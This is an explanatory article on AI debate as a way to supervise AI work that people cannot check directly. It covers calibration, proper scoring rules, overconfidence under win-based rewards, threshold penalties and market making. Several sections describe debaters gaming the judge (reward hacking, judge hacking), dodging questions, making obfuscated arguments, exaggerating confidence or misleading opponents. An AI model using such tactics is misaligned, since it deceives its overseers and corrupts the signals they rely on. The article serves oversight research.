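# Scoring confidence in AI debate: penalties for overconfidence and rewards for calibration

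## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to be calibrated?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check without help. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge. The judge is a person or model that is weaker or less informed than the debaters. The judge's decision either determines the debaters' reward in training or helps someone reach an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

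Calibration is an older idea than AI debate and has a long history in weather forecasting. Forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which they announce an 80% chance of rain. Calibration matters for debate because a judge who cannot verify a claim has to rely partly on how confident the debater sounds, and a debater rewarded for winning has some reason to sound more confident than it should.

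### Work that people cannot check

AI developers often train their systems on human ratings of whether an output is good. Irving and colleagues ask how far this method can go. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others but can still recognize when those are done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built simulated robot. For harder tasks, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to find, and the ratings then start to reward whatever looks right. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which should be expected to produce lazy and wrong physics.

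*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more current example, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many small choices and unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished product directly. AI systems can also produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them, a problem that Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to ease in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

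In mathematics, a computer can check work that people can't follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that it came with no human-readable paper. Mathematicians cannot yet follow it, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), but the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed within a day that it is correct. A social-science paper can't be checked this way. Debate is meant for work like that, which somebody has to judge but can't judge alone.

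### The debate game

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximize its probability of winning.

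Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to award the win to the debater "who said the most useful true thing". Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, not when the judge first feels sure. This matters because the judge could have felt sure after each of the first three moves and been wrong at least once.

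The case for debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater that lies should usually lose to one that exposes the lie. The authors hope that at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not others.

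Their evidence came from a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the six pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false label in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images. Without the advance commitment, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time. The result is encouraging but limited, because the debaters could not fake pixels, whereas a debater using ordinary language can assert anything.

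The word "debate" now covers several practices, and results for one often have little bearing on another. The original proposal is a training method, and once training is over, the developer can take the model's answer without running the debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticized it, and a weaker model judged the exchange eight times. Alice's reward r was the share of votes in her favor and Bob's was 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. With Bob, the judge's verdicts tracked the right answers for much longer.

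Debate can also help a judge without any training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific topic, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, the usual comparison, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). With weaker AI models as judges, the results were mixed. The human gain was modest, since random guessing would score 50%, and the judges began below that partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

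In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise, often with a vote at the end. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rightly distinguish this from debate before a judge. Multi-agent debate aims at better joint answers and has no judge to persuade, so models are not rewarded for sounding sure. The arguing may contribute little to its benefits. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement across seven language benchmarks.

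### Narrowing a dispute to one subclaim

The 2018 paper argues that a short exchange could settle a question whose full justification runs to thousands of pages. Its reasoning is that long arguments are usually long because they branch, and a debate needs to follow only one branch.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and so on until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of a trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check one number.

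In recursive debate, a debater breaks a claim into smaller subclaims, and the judge's ruling on the last disputed subclaim decides the whole debate. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Barnes and colleagues began with free-form debates between people on physics puzzles, and found that the dishonest side could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them, and keep returning to its most appealing point. Recursive debate was partly a response to these tactics. Each round takes up one challenged objection, and the next round addresses only that objection. Recursion doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

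A count of primes is either right or wrong, but many good arguments combine several pieces of weak evidence. If the opponent can win by showing that any one piece could be false, a sound argument of this kind always loses. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. If a debater gives a shaky piece of evidence 60% confidence, the opponent can't win just by showing that it might be false. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needs experiments. The proposal also needs a definition of overstatement.

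### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Take a debater that makes ten claims. It gives five of them a probability of 80% and the other five 20%. Four of the first five turn out true, and one of the second five. The debater is calibrated, since its stated probabilities match the frequencies. (Ten claims are far too few to establish this in practice. Even a perfectly calibrated debater would get exactly four out of five on the first group only about 41% of the time.)

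Now suppose another debater sorts the same ten claims into the same two groups but assigns them probabilities of 100% and 0%. It is overconfident because its probabilities are too extreme for how often it is right. Its accuracy, the share of claims on which it leans the right way, is still eight out of ten, so measuring accuracy cannot detect the overconfidence.

Calibration, on the other hand, does not measure discrimination, which is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Five of the ten claims are true, so a debater that says 50% to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its answers give the judge no reason to believe any claim over another. The 50% is the base rate, the overall share of claims that are true, and a debater can be calibrated by knowing only that.

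Low calibration error can mislead even working researchers. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method of adjusting image classifiers' probabilities that an earlier study had singled out for its low calibration error. On a dataset with 100 kinds of image, the method cut the error, measured one class at a time, by more than 90%, but it also cut the share of images classified correctly from 77.5% to 48.3%.

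### Scores that make honesty pay

A single number can take both qualities into account. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for the US Weather Bureau. He worried that forecasters were "playing the system", announcing whatever would score well in place of what they expected. For a yes-or-no claim the Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large.) In his example it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here, while the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored about 0.095.

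The average Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the claims were to begin with. Resin uses this breakdown to show what the adjusted classifiers had lost. For the ten claims above, the uncertainty term is 0.25 and the rest is as follows.

| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
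| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Brier score has a further property that matters more for training. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. To see that the Brier score qualifies, suppose a debater believes a claim with probability q but reports p. With probability q the claim is true and the loss is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it is false and the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

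q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplying out gives p² − 2pq + q, which is the same as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. An honest report therefore minimizes the expected penalty, and misreporting increases it by exactly (p − q)².

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between p and o instead of its square, the expected loss would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q + p(1 − 2q). When q is above 50%, this falls as p rises, so a debater that was 60% sure would do best by claiming certainty.

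The other standard choice is the logarithmic score: the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and the loss is the score with its sign reversed. The expected loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is again least at p = q. Subtracting the loss from an honest report leaves the cost of misreporting:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

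This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q. It measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. If −log p is the surprise at an outcome that was given probability p, the KL divergence is the average extra surprise from using p when the correct probability is q. It is zero only when the two are equal.

The two rules part ways near certainty. Below is what exaggeration costs a debater whose real belief is 80%, using natural logarithms.

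| Reported probability | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.036 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 0.040 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.040 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, going from 99% to 100% confidence barely increases this debater's penalty. But under the logarithmic score, a single false claim made with complete certainty brings an infinite loss, so the debater's average loss stays infinite however good its later forecasts are.

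## Why does rewarding the winner reward overconfidence?

A debater that wants a good score under a proper scoring rule does best by reporting its confidence honestly. In the 2018 game, the debater wants to win instead. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 sequel to *Writeup*, gives an example of how much these aims can differ.

Suppose the evidence makes a claim 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98% and its rival says 99.99%. If the claim turns out true, the judge prefers the rival, whose number was closer to 100%. That happens 98% of the time, so training that rewards wins will push debaters toward 99.99%.

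Small doubts add up over a long argument. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments about physics problems as trees of subclaims, two of the trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half filled in. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was roughly 100% against 96%. If an argument needs 30 independent steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 55% chance of being right. If a rival debater claims 99.99% for each step, that chance appears to be 99.7%. A judge who accepted the rival's numbers would be almost certain of an argument that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

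### Paying the score instead of the win

The remedy in *Debate update* is to score each debater's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule and train the debater to maximize its expected score instead of its chance of winning. The paper names "KL distance" as the rule and also describes it informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over another.

The natural way to turn this into a reward is to take the difference between the two debaters' logarithmic scores. If debater 1 says p₁ and debater 2 says p₂, debater 1 receives

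log(p₁/p₂) if the claim is true, and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)) if it is false,

and debater 2 receives the same amount with the sign reversed. A debater that gave the actual outcome twice the probability its opponent did gains log 2, whatever the two numbers were. When debater 1 reports the correct probability, its average gain is the KL divergence of p₂ from p₁.

The table below shows what the rival in the example gains or loses relative to the honest debater. Brier differences have their sign reversed, so higher is better in both rows.

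| Scoring rule | Claim true (98%) | Claim false (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | +0.020 | −5.30 | −0.086 |
| Brier | +0.0004 | −0.039 | −0.0004 |

The rival still comes out ahead 98% of the time under either rule. It loses on average because its rare losses are much larger than its usual gains. Under the logarithmic score, it needs about 264 true claims to make up for each false one, but one claim in 50 is false.

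Both rules make 98% the best report, but the Brier score is again far more lenient near certainty. Comparing raw penalties between the rules can't show this, because multiplying a score by ten doesn't change the incentives. Instead, we can compare this exaggeration with a more ordinary one under each rule, such as saying 90% when one believes 80%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for going from 98% to 99.99% is about one twenty-fifth of the penalty for going from 80% to 90%. Under the logarithmic score, it is about twice as large. A developer who worries about false near-certainty should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, or something like it. However, the reward would occasionally swing sharply, and the developer would have to cap the stated probabilities to keep it finite.

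The difference of two proper scores stays proper if debater 1 can't affect its opponent's score. Debater 1's expected reward is its own expected score minus its opponent's. Since the second term is then a constant, debater 1 does best by maximizing the first, which it does by being honest. The game remains zero-sum, as in the 2018 proposal. The same method works with more than two participants. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) center each forecaster's payment on the average payment to all the others, which rewards the better predictors and still induces truthful reports.

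The condition about the opponent's score is easy to meet when forecasters submit numbers privately, but harder in a debate, where debaters talk to each other. Suppose both would have said 98%, and debater 1 talks its opponent down to 60%. Debater 1 then expects to gain 0.42, about five times what the honest debater gained from the rival's exaggeration. So the difference rule rewards a debater for reporting its own confidence honestly, but also gives it a reason to mislead its opponent. Having both debaters commit to their numbers before they hear each other would remove that reason, but their numbers then couldn't reflect anything they learned from the exchange. The rule also assumes that someone can establish whether the claim was true.

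### Contests with a single prize

When the debater with the better score gets the whole reward, the margin between the scores no longer matters, which is enough to undo the penalty for overconfidence. Forecasting researchers know this effect well because most real forecasting competitions work this way.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who receive a proper score but also care about doing better than someone else. It finds that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward zero or one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen,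 which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she gets the better score whenever the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning rises to 80%.

Her opponent can do the same to her. Suppose both contestants think the event is more likely than not, and a coin toss decides ties. Then whoever reports the lower number would do better by going above the other, and if both report the same number below 100%, each would gain by going slightly higher. The only stable result is that both report 100%, so someone who is 51% sure gives the same number as someone who is 99% sure.

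People do play this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball results, modeled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this is bad for the organizer, because the forecasts aren't honest and the forecasters spend effort outguessing each other that they could have spent predicting the events.

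Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident when they compete. An AI debater that reports 99% and is right 80% of the time may have an accurate internal estimate of 80%. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a decision maker who allows for the exaggeration can still reach calibrated probabilities. A judge could do the same, but only while debaters with different beliefs report different probabilities, and not once they all report 100%.

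A longer contest changes which dishonest report is likely to beat an honest one, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a debate covers 35 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, and the debater with the better total logarithmic score wins. The rival that always says 99.99% now beats the honest debater only if every claim is true, which happens 49% of the time. But a debater that says 97.9% on every claim beats the honest one whenever at least one claim is false, which happens 51% of the time.

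More generally, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one in which the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but a contest has only finitely many possible winners, so an honest report can't always beat every other one.

Their repair is to draw the winner by lottery, with odds that depend on the scores. They call it the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With two debaters and one claim, debater 1 wins with probability

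½ + ½(S₁ − S₂)

where S is a proper score between 0 and 1, for instance one minus the Brier score. The chance of winning is now itself a proper score, so a debater that cares only about winning has a reason to be honest. In the 98% example, the exaggerating rival wins 50.02% of the time if the claim is true and 48.03% if it is false, or 49.98% overall. Under the ordinary prize it won 98% of the time.

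The lottery removes the reward for exaggerating but barely penalizes it, since the rival loses only 0.02 percentage points. This weakness isn't specific to this lottery, because Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, no other truthful contest between two forecasters over a single event picks the more accurate one more often. The organizer also can't get a larger penalty by switching to the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no truthful contest satisfying similar conditions can rank forecasters' chances of winning by an unbounded score.

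These limits apply to contests that must name a winner. Organizers have good reasons to want one, such as gaining publicity and avoiding many small payments. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a winner, because a reward can be any number. The Google experiment on mathematics problems already rewarded its debaters with fractions of a win. For training, using the difference directly as the reward seems better, and the lottery is mainly useful where something outside the developer's control requires a single winner.

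Dividing each debater's score by the sum of the two scores keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but it biases reports toward the less likely outcome because the sum depends on whether the claim is true. If the score is one minus the Brier score, a debater that believes a claim is 90% likely to be true, and whose opponent reports 90%, does best by reporting about 79%. The formula for ELF avoids this bias by subtracting instead of dividing.

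Some theorists still have the judge pick a single winner, without using stated probabilities. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett (2025) assumes that each debater wants to be chosen and asks which rule leads to the better decision. The arguments available to each debater depend on the facts. In one example, an economist can respond to a politician more flexibly when more historical examples support the economist's side. Such a rule could help a judge choose between two courses of action, but it doesn't give the judge a probability.

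### Claims that depend on one another

Witkowski and colleagues' second lottery, for contests over many events, holds one draw per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. Honesty is the best strategy only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. The subclaims of an argument often won't meet this condition, because debaters choose them to bear on the same conclusion.

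Barnes and Christiano encountered dependence between claims for a more basic reason. Separate probabilities for each claim can leave out what a debater knows. In their example, the dishonest debater argues that claims A and B together show the honest answer to be wrong. The honest debater is confident in its answer for other reasons, so it concludes that A and B can't both be true, but it doesn't know which is false.

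If the honest debater gives A and B 50% each, both numbers are right, but the judge can't work out from them how likely A and B are to be true together. That probability could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and it is 25% if the claims are independent. A judge who assumed independence would give the dishonest argument, which needs both claims, a 25% chance, even though the honest debater thinks it has no chance.

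The fix is to make the probabilities conditional. When one debater poses a series of questions, both debaters answer each one on the assumption that the poser's earlier answers were correct. The honest debater now says that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. The ordinary rule for combining probabilities,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

then gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is what the debater believes. The fix also helps the debate along. The debaters disagree sharply about B given A, so the opponent has a definite place to attack.

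Conditional probabilities work less well when the argument is long. Suppose the dishonest debater offers 100 steps, of which exactly one is false, and the honest debater can't tell which. The honest debater's correct conditional probability is 99% for the first step and still 98% for the fiftieth. It falls to 50% at the ninety-ninth step and 0% at the hundredth, because if the first 99 steps are true, the last must be false. These probabilities are correct, and together they imply certainty that the argument fails. But the last steps get the lowest probabilities only because of the order in which the dishonest debater listed them. A judge who examined the hundredth step alone would find it true 99 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano say their rules don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments like this one.

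Scoring is also harder. In the A-and-B example, A is false half the time, and when it is, a statement about B given A can't be scored as right or wrong. Somebody therefore has to settle A before scoring the statement. Scoring the honest debater's 0% on the hundredth step would require settling the other 99 steps, which is the work debate was supposed to spare the judge.

### Penalties with a threshold

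It is also possible to discourage bluffing without asking for a number. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models make things up partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring its reply like this:

- 1 point for a right answer
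- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"

A model that gives an answer with probability p of being right scores an average of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points. This simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t.

At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 98% sure expects 0.92 points from answering, and one that is 80% sure expects 0.2. At 70% the expectation is −0.2, so the model should say that it doesn't know. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would make it worth answering at anything above 67%. The later version in *Nature*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has the correct figure.)

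The judge can learn from the reply only whether the model's confidence is above or below 75%. The debaters at 98% and 99.99% would both answer and get the same score. Only a threshold between their confidence levels would separate them. At t = 0.99, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points, so a debater that is 98% sure would lose one point on average by answering.

In exchange, the rule can draw out the most useful answer the model is confident enough to give, rather than just a probability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioral calibration. Suppose a model is 40% sure that a bridge opened in 1931 and 90% sure that it opened in the early 1930s. Under a proper scoring rule, it can answer "1931, 40%". With a threshold of 75%, and a grader who accepts less precise answers, it needs an answer it is sure enough of, which is "the early 1930s". This also suits arguments in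 ordinary prose, where a percentage in every sentence would be awkward. An auditor can check the behavior by comparing the share of right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

Proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, as Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, crediting earlier statisticians. The Brier score is an example. If we multiply the points above by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If we then draw t at random between 0 and 1, a debater that reports p answers whenever t is below p. On average it gets p − p²/2 if the claim is true and −p²/2 if it is false. These averages equal half the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report.

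This is also why the Brier score is lenient near certainty. Saying 99.99% instead of 98% matters only at thresholds between those two numbers, and a random draw lands there about 2% of the time. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near 0 and 1. A developer could therefore choose the weights directly, based on the confidence levels at which a mistake does the most harm.

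Telling a model the rule doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to four leading models of late 2025 and tested them on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon tested 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that probability with t. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means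 ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. The leading models clearly respond to the threshold more than these did, so the result may be due more to the models' small size than to the rule. Still, it shows that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence.

Training on the rule might work better than stating it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of the reward and got no consistent gains. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate component to predict which of its answers were right. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, this component raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second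 set of questions, it still did worse than never answering. The reward training was short, with 504 questions, so its result isn't much evidence against the approach. But Terven and colleagues give a reason for caution that applies to every rule discussed here, which is that a score gives a model an incentive to act on its true chance of being right but can't ensure that the model knows that chance.

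In a debate, a threshold penalty has the same weakness as any other score if the higher scorer wins the prize. At t = 0.75, a debater that is 70% sure should abstain, which scores zero. A rival with the same belief that answers anyway scores 1 point and wins 70% of the time, even though its average score is −0.2. The developer again has to base the reward on the difference in scores, not on who wins.

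*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 LessWrong post, recommends borrowing rules from American competitive policy debate but has no rule for scoring confidence. It mainly aims to stop a critic from saving its best objection for the final turn, when nobody can reply. Policy debate bans new arguments in the last four speeches and lets the side defending the proposition speak first and last. In the comments, a former debater who now works on AI debate mentions recursion payments, in which a debater gives up some reward to continue the argument. The commenter adds that conceding a point makes little sense in the current protocol unless concessions are rewarded. A debater that states 98% confidence when it could have stated 99.99% is making a small concession of this kind.

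## What can a debater's stated probability be scored against?

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for honestly reporting how likely they think an outcome is. For a weather forecaster, the outcome is whether it rains. Debates often have no answer to look up, so the developer has to choose a reference outcome to score against. A debater that wants the best score will forecast whatever outcome the developer chooses, so that choice determines what the debater's probabilities mean.

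### Known answers

The simplest choice is to train debaters on questions with an answer key, such as mathematics problems. On these questions, a debater does best by reporting the probability it actually believes. The developer then bets that a debater calibrated on these questions will stay calibrated on questions without an answer key.

Calibration learned on questions with answer keys may not carry over to questions without them, for two reasons. The debater may have learned only how often it is right on questions like the training ones, so the internal signs that go with an 80% success rate in algebra might go with 55% in social science. Or the debater may be able to tell which questions have a key, in which case nothing rewards it for honesty on the others. A developer can test for the first problem by training on some subjects and measuring calibration on different ones that also have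 keys. That would be useful evidence, but it can't directly measure calibration on the subjects debate is for, which have no key.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. If a key gives the wrong answer for 5% of claims, a debater that is certain of a claim scores best by saying 95%. This effect is small with a good key but large when the developer replaces the key with a judge who is often wrong.

### The judge's verdict

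A debate always produces a verdict, so scoring against it costs nothing extra. But the debater then forecasts the judge instead of the truth. Suppose the debater believes a claim with probability 0.70, and the judge accepts 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The chance that the judge accepts this claim is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845,

so the debater's best report is 84.5%. Reporting 70% would add (0.845 − 0.70)², or about 0.021, to its expected Brier loss. With the same judge, other beliefs lead to these reports:

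| Debater's belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 90% | 91.5% |
| 100% | 95% |

The debater overstates its confidence when its belief is below about 92% and understates it above that. It gives 60% to a claim it knows is false. A developer who checked these reports against the judge's verdicts would find them perfectly calibrated.

If the developer knew the judge's two acceptance rates, it could recover the debater's belief by subtracting 0.60 from the stated probability and dividing the result by 0.35. It could estimate the rates using questions with known answers. But the rates probably differ between topics, and they will change as the debaters get better at arguing.

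The debater can also influence the verdict. If the judge will accept a claim with probability v and the debater reports v, the debater's expected Brier loss is v(1 − v), which is 0.131 at 84.5% and 0.01 at 99%. The debater therefore gains by making the judge more predictable, whether or not the judge is right. This is one route to judge hacking, which means raising one's reward by exploiting the judge's errors.

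Some proposals score debaters against the judge's decisions and try to make the judge's mistakes easier to correct. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a December 2020 post, has the judge score each move separately, because there is "no source of ground truth" for telling real rebuttals from fake ones. A debater gets 1 point for a rebuttal that convinces the judge and loses 2 points if the opponent then rebuts it. If both debaters are honest, neither gains by starting to lie, because the other would expose the lie on the next turn. But the post acknowledges that honesty may not be the only equilibrium. If some misleading rebuttal can convince the judge against every argument, including true ones, an honest statement can be attacked as easily as a dishonest one. A debater who doesn't know whether the opponent is honest may then do best by conceding early, whoever is right.

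### How much more the truth pays

When the judge sets the reward, we can ask how much more a debater earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the agent score difference:

log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI system argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that instead. These come from two separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge ends up at 0.8 in the first run and 0.6 in the second, the difference in log probabilities is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. If we treat the judge's acceptance rates in the last example as probabilities, the difference is log(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46.

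Earlier experiments mostly measured how often the judge was right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this can give a useless protocol a high score. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would usually be right. But that judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the model would score the same for arguing either answer, and the agent score difference would be zero. The objection seems right for anyone who plans to train on the judge's decisions, since the protocol should then be assessed by what it rewards rather than by how the model behaved before training.

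One experiment tested several protocols on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. GPT-4o mini judged the arguments of stronger models, some of which had a calculator. To avoid infinite values, the experiment used a Brier version of the measure, which equals twice the difference between p(true) and p(false).

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier) | Gap between p(true) and p(false) |
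|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone, no arguments | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate ranked first, but the judge did nearly as well alone, which suggests that these problems weren't hard enough to show much. The consultancy result is more striking, because being able to question the adviser seems to have made the judge much easier to mislead than reading a single argument did. Extra turns made no clear difference to debate, but the truth had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive. These results are early, since they come from one judge model and 100 questions. The method also needs known answers and models that will lie when instructed to, and the paper warns that protocols that do well on it may work only where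 the truth is available.

### The judge's later belief

A judge who accepts a false claim might reject it after hearing one more argument. Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, therefore uses the judge's belief at the end of a long exchange as the reference outcome. It works like this:

1. A predictor model states the probability that the judge will give to a claim at the end.
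2. An adversary model produces an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor sees the argument and predicts again.
4. The two repeat this until the predictions stop changing.
5. The developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. The predictor sets a price, and the adversary is a trader who profits by moving it. If no argument can move the price further, the price should equal the probability the judge would assign after hearing all the arguments.

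The predictor does best by reporting the judge's expected final belief. Suppose further arguments would cut the judge's acceptance of false claims from 60% to 20% without affecting true ones. A predictor that believes a claim with probability 0.70 would then report 72.5% instead of 84.5%. Market making therefore brings the judge closer to the truth to the extent that more argument improves the judge. Hubinger acknowledges that some judges may find false arguments more convincing than true ones however long the exchange lasts.

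A commenter's coin-flipping example shows another way the gap can remain. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, of which 700 show heads. The predictor and adversary can see them all, but the judge sees only the coins the adversary reveals and assumes that half of the rest are heads. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random, the judge will see about seven heads and add 495 for the 990 hidden coins. The predictor therefore scores best by predicting about 502, even though it can see that the answer is 700.

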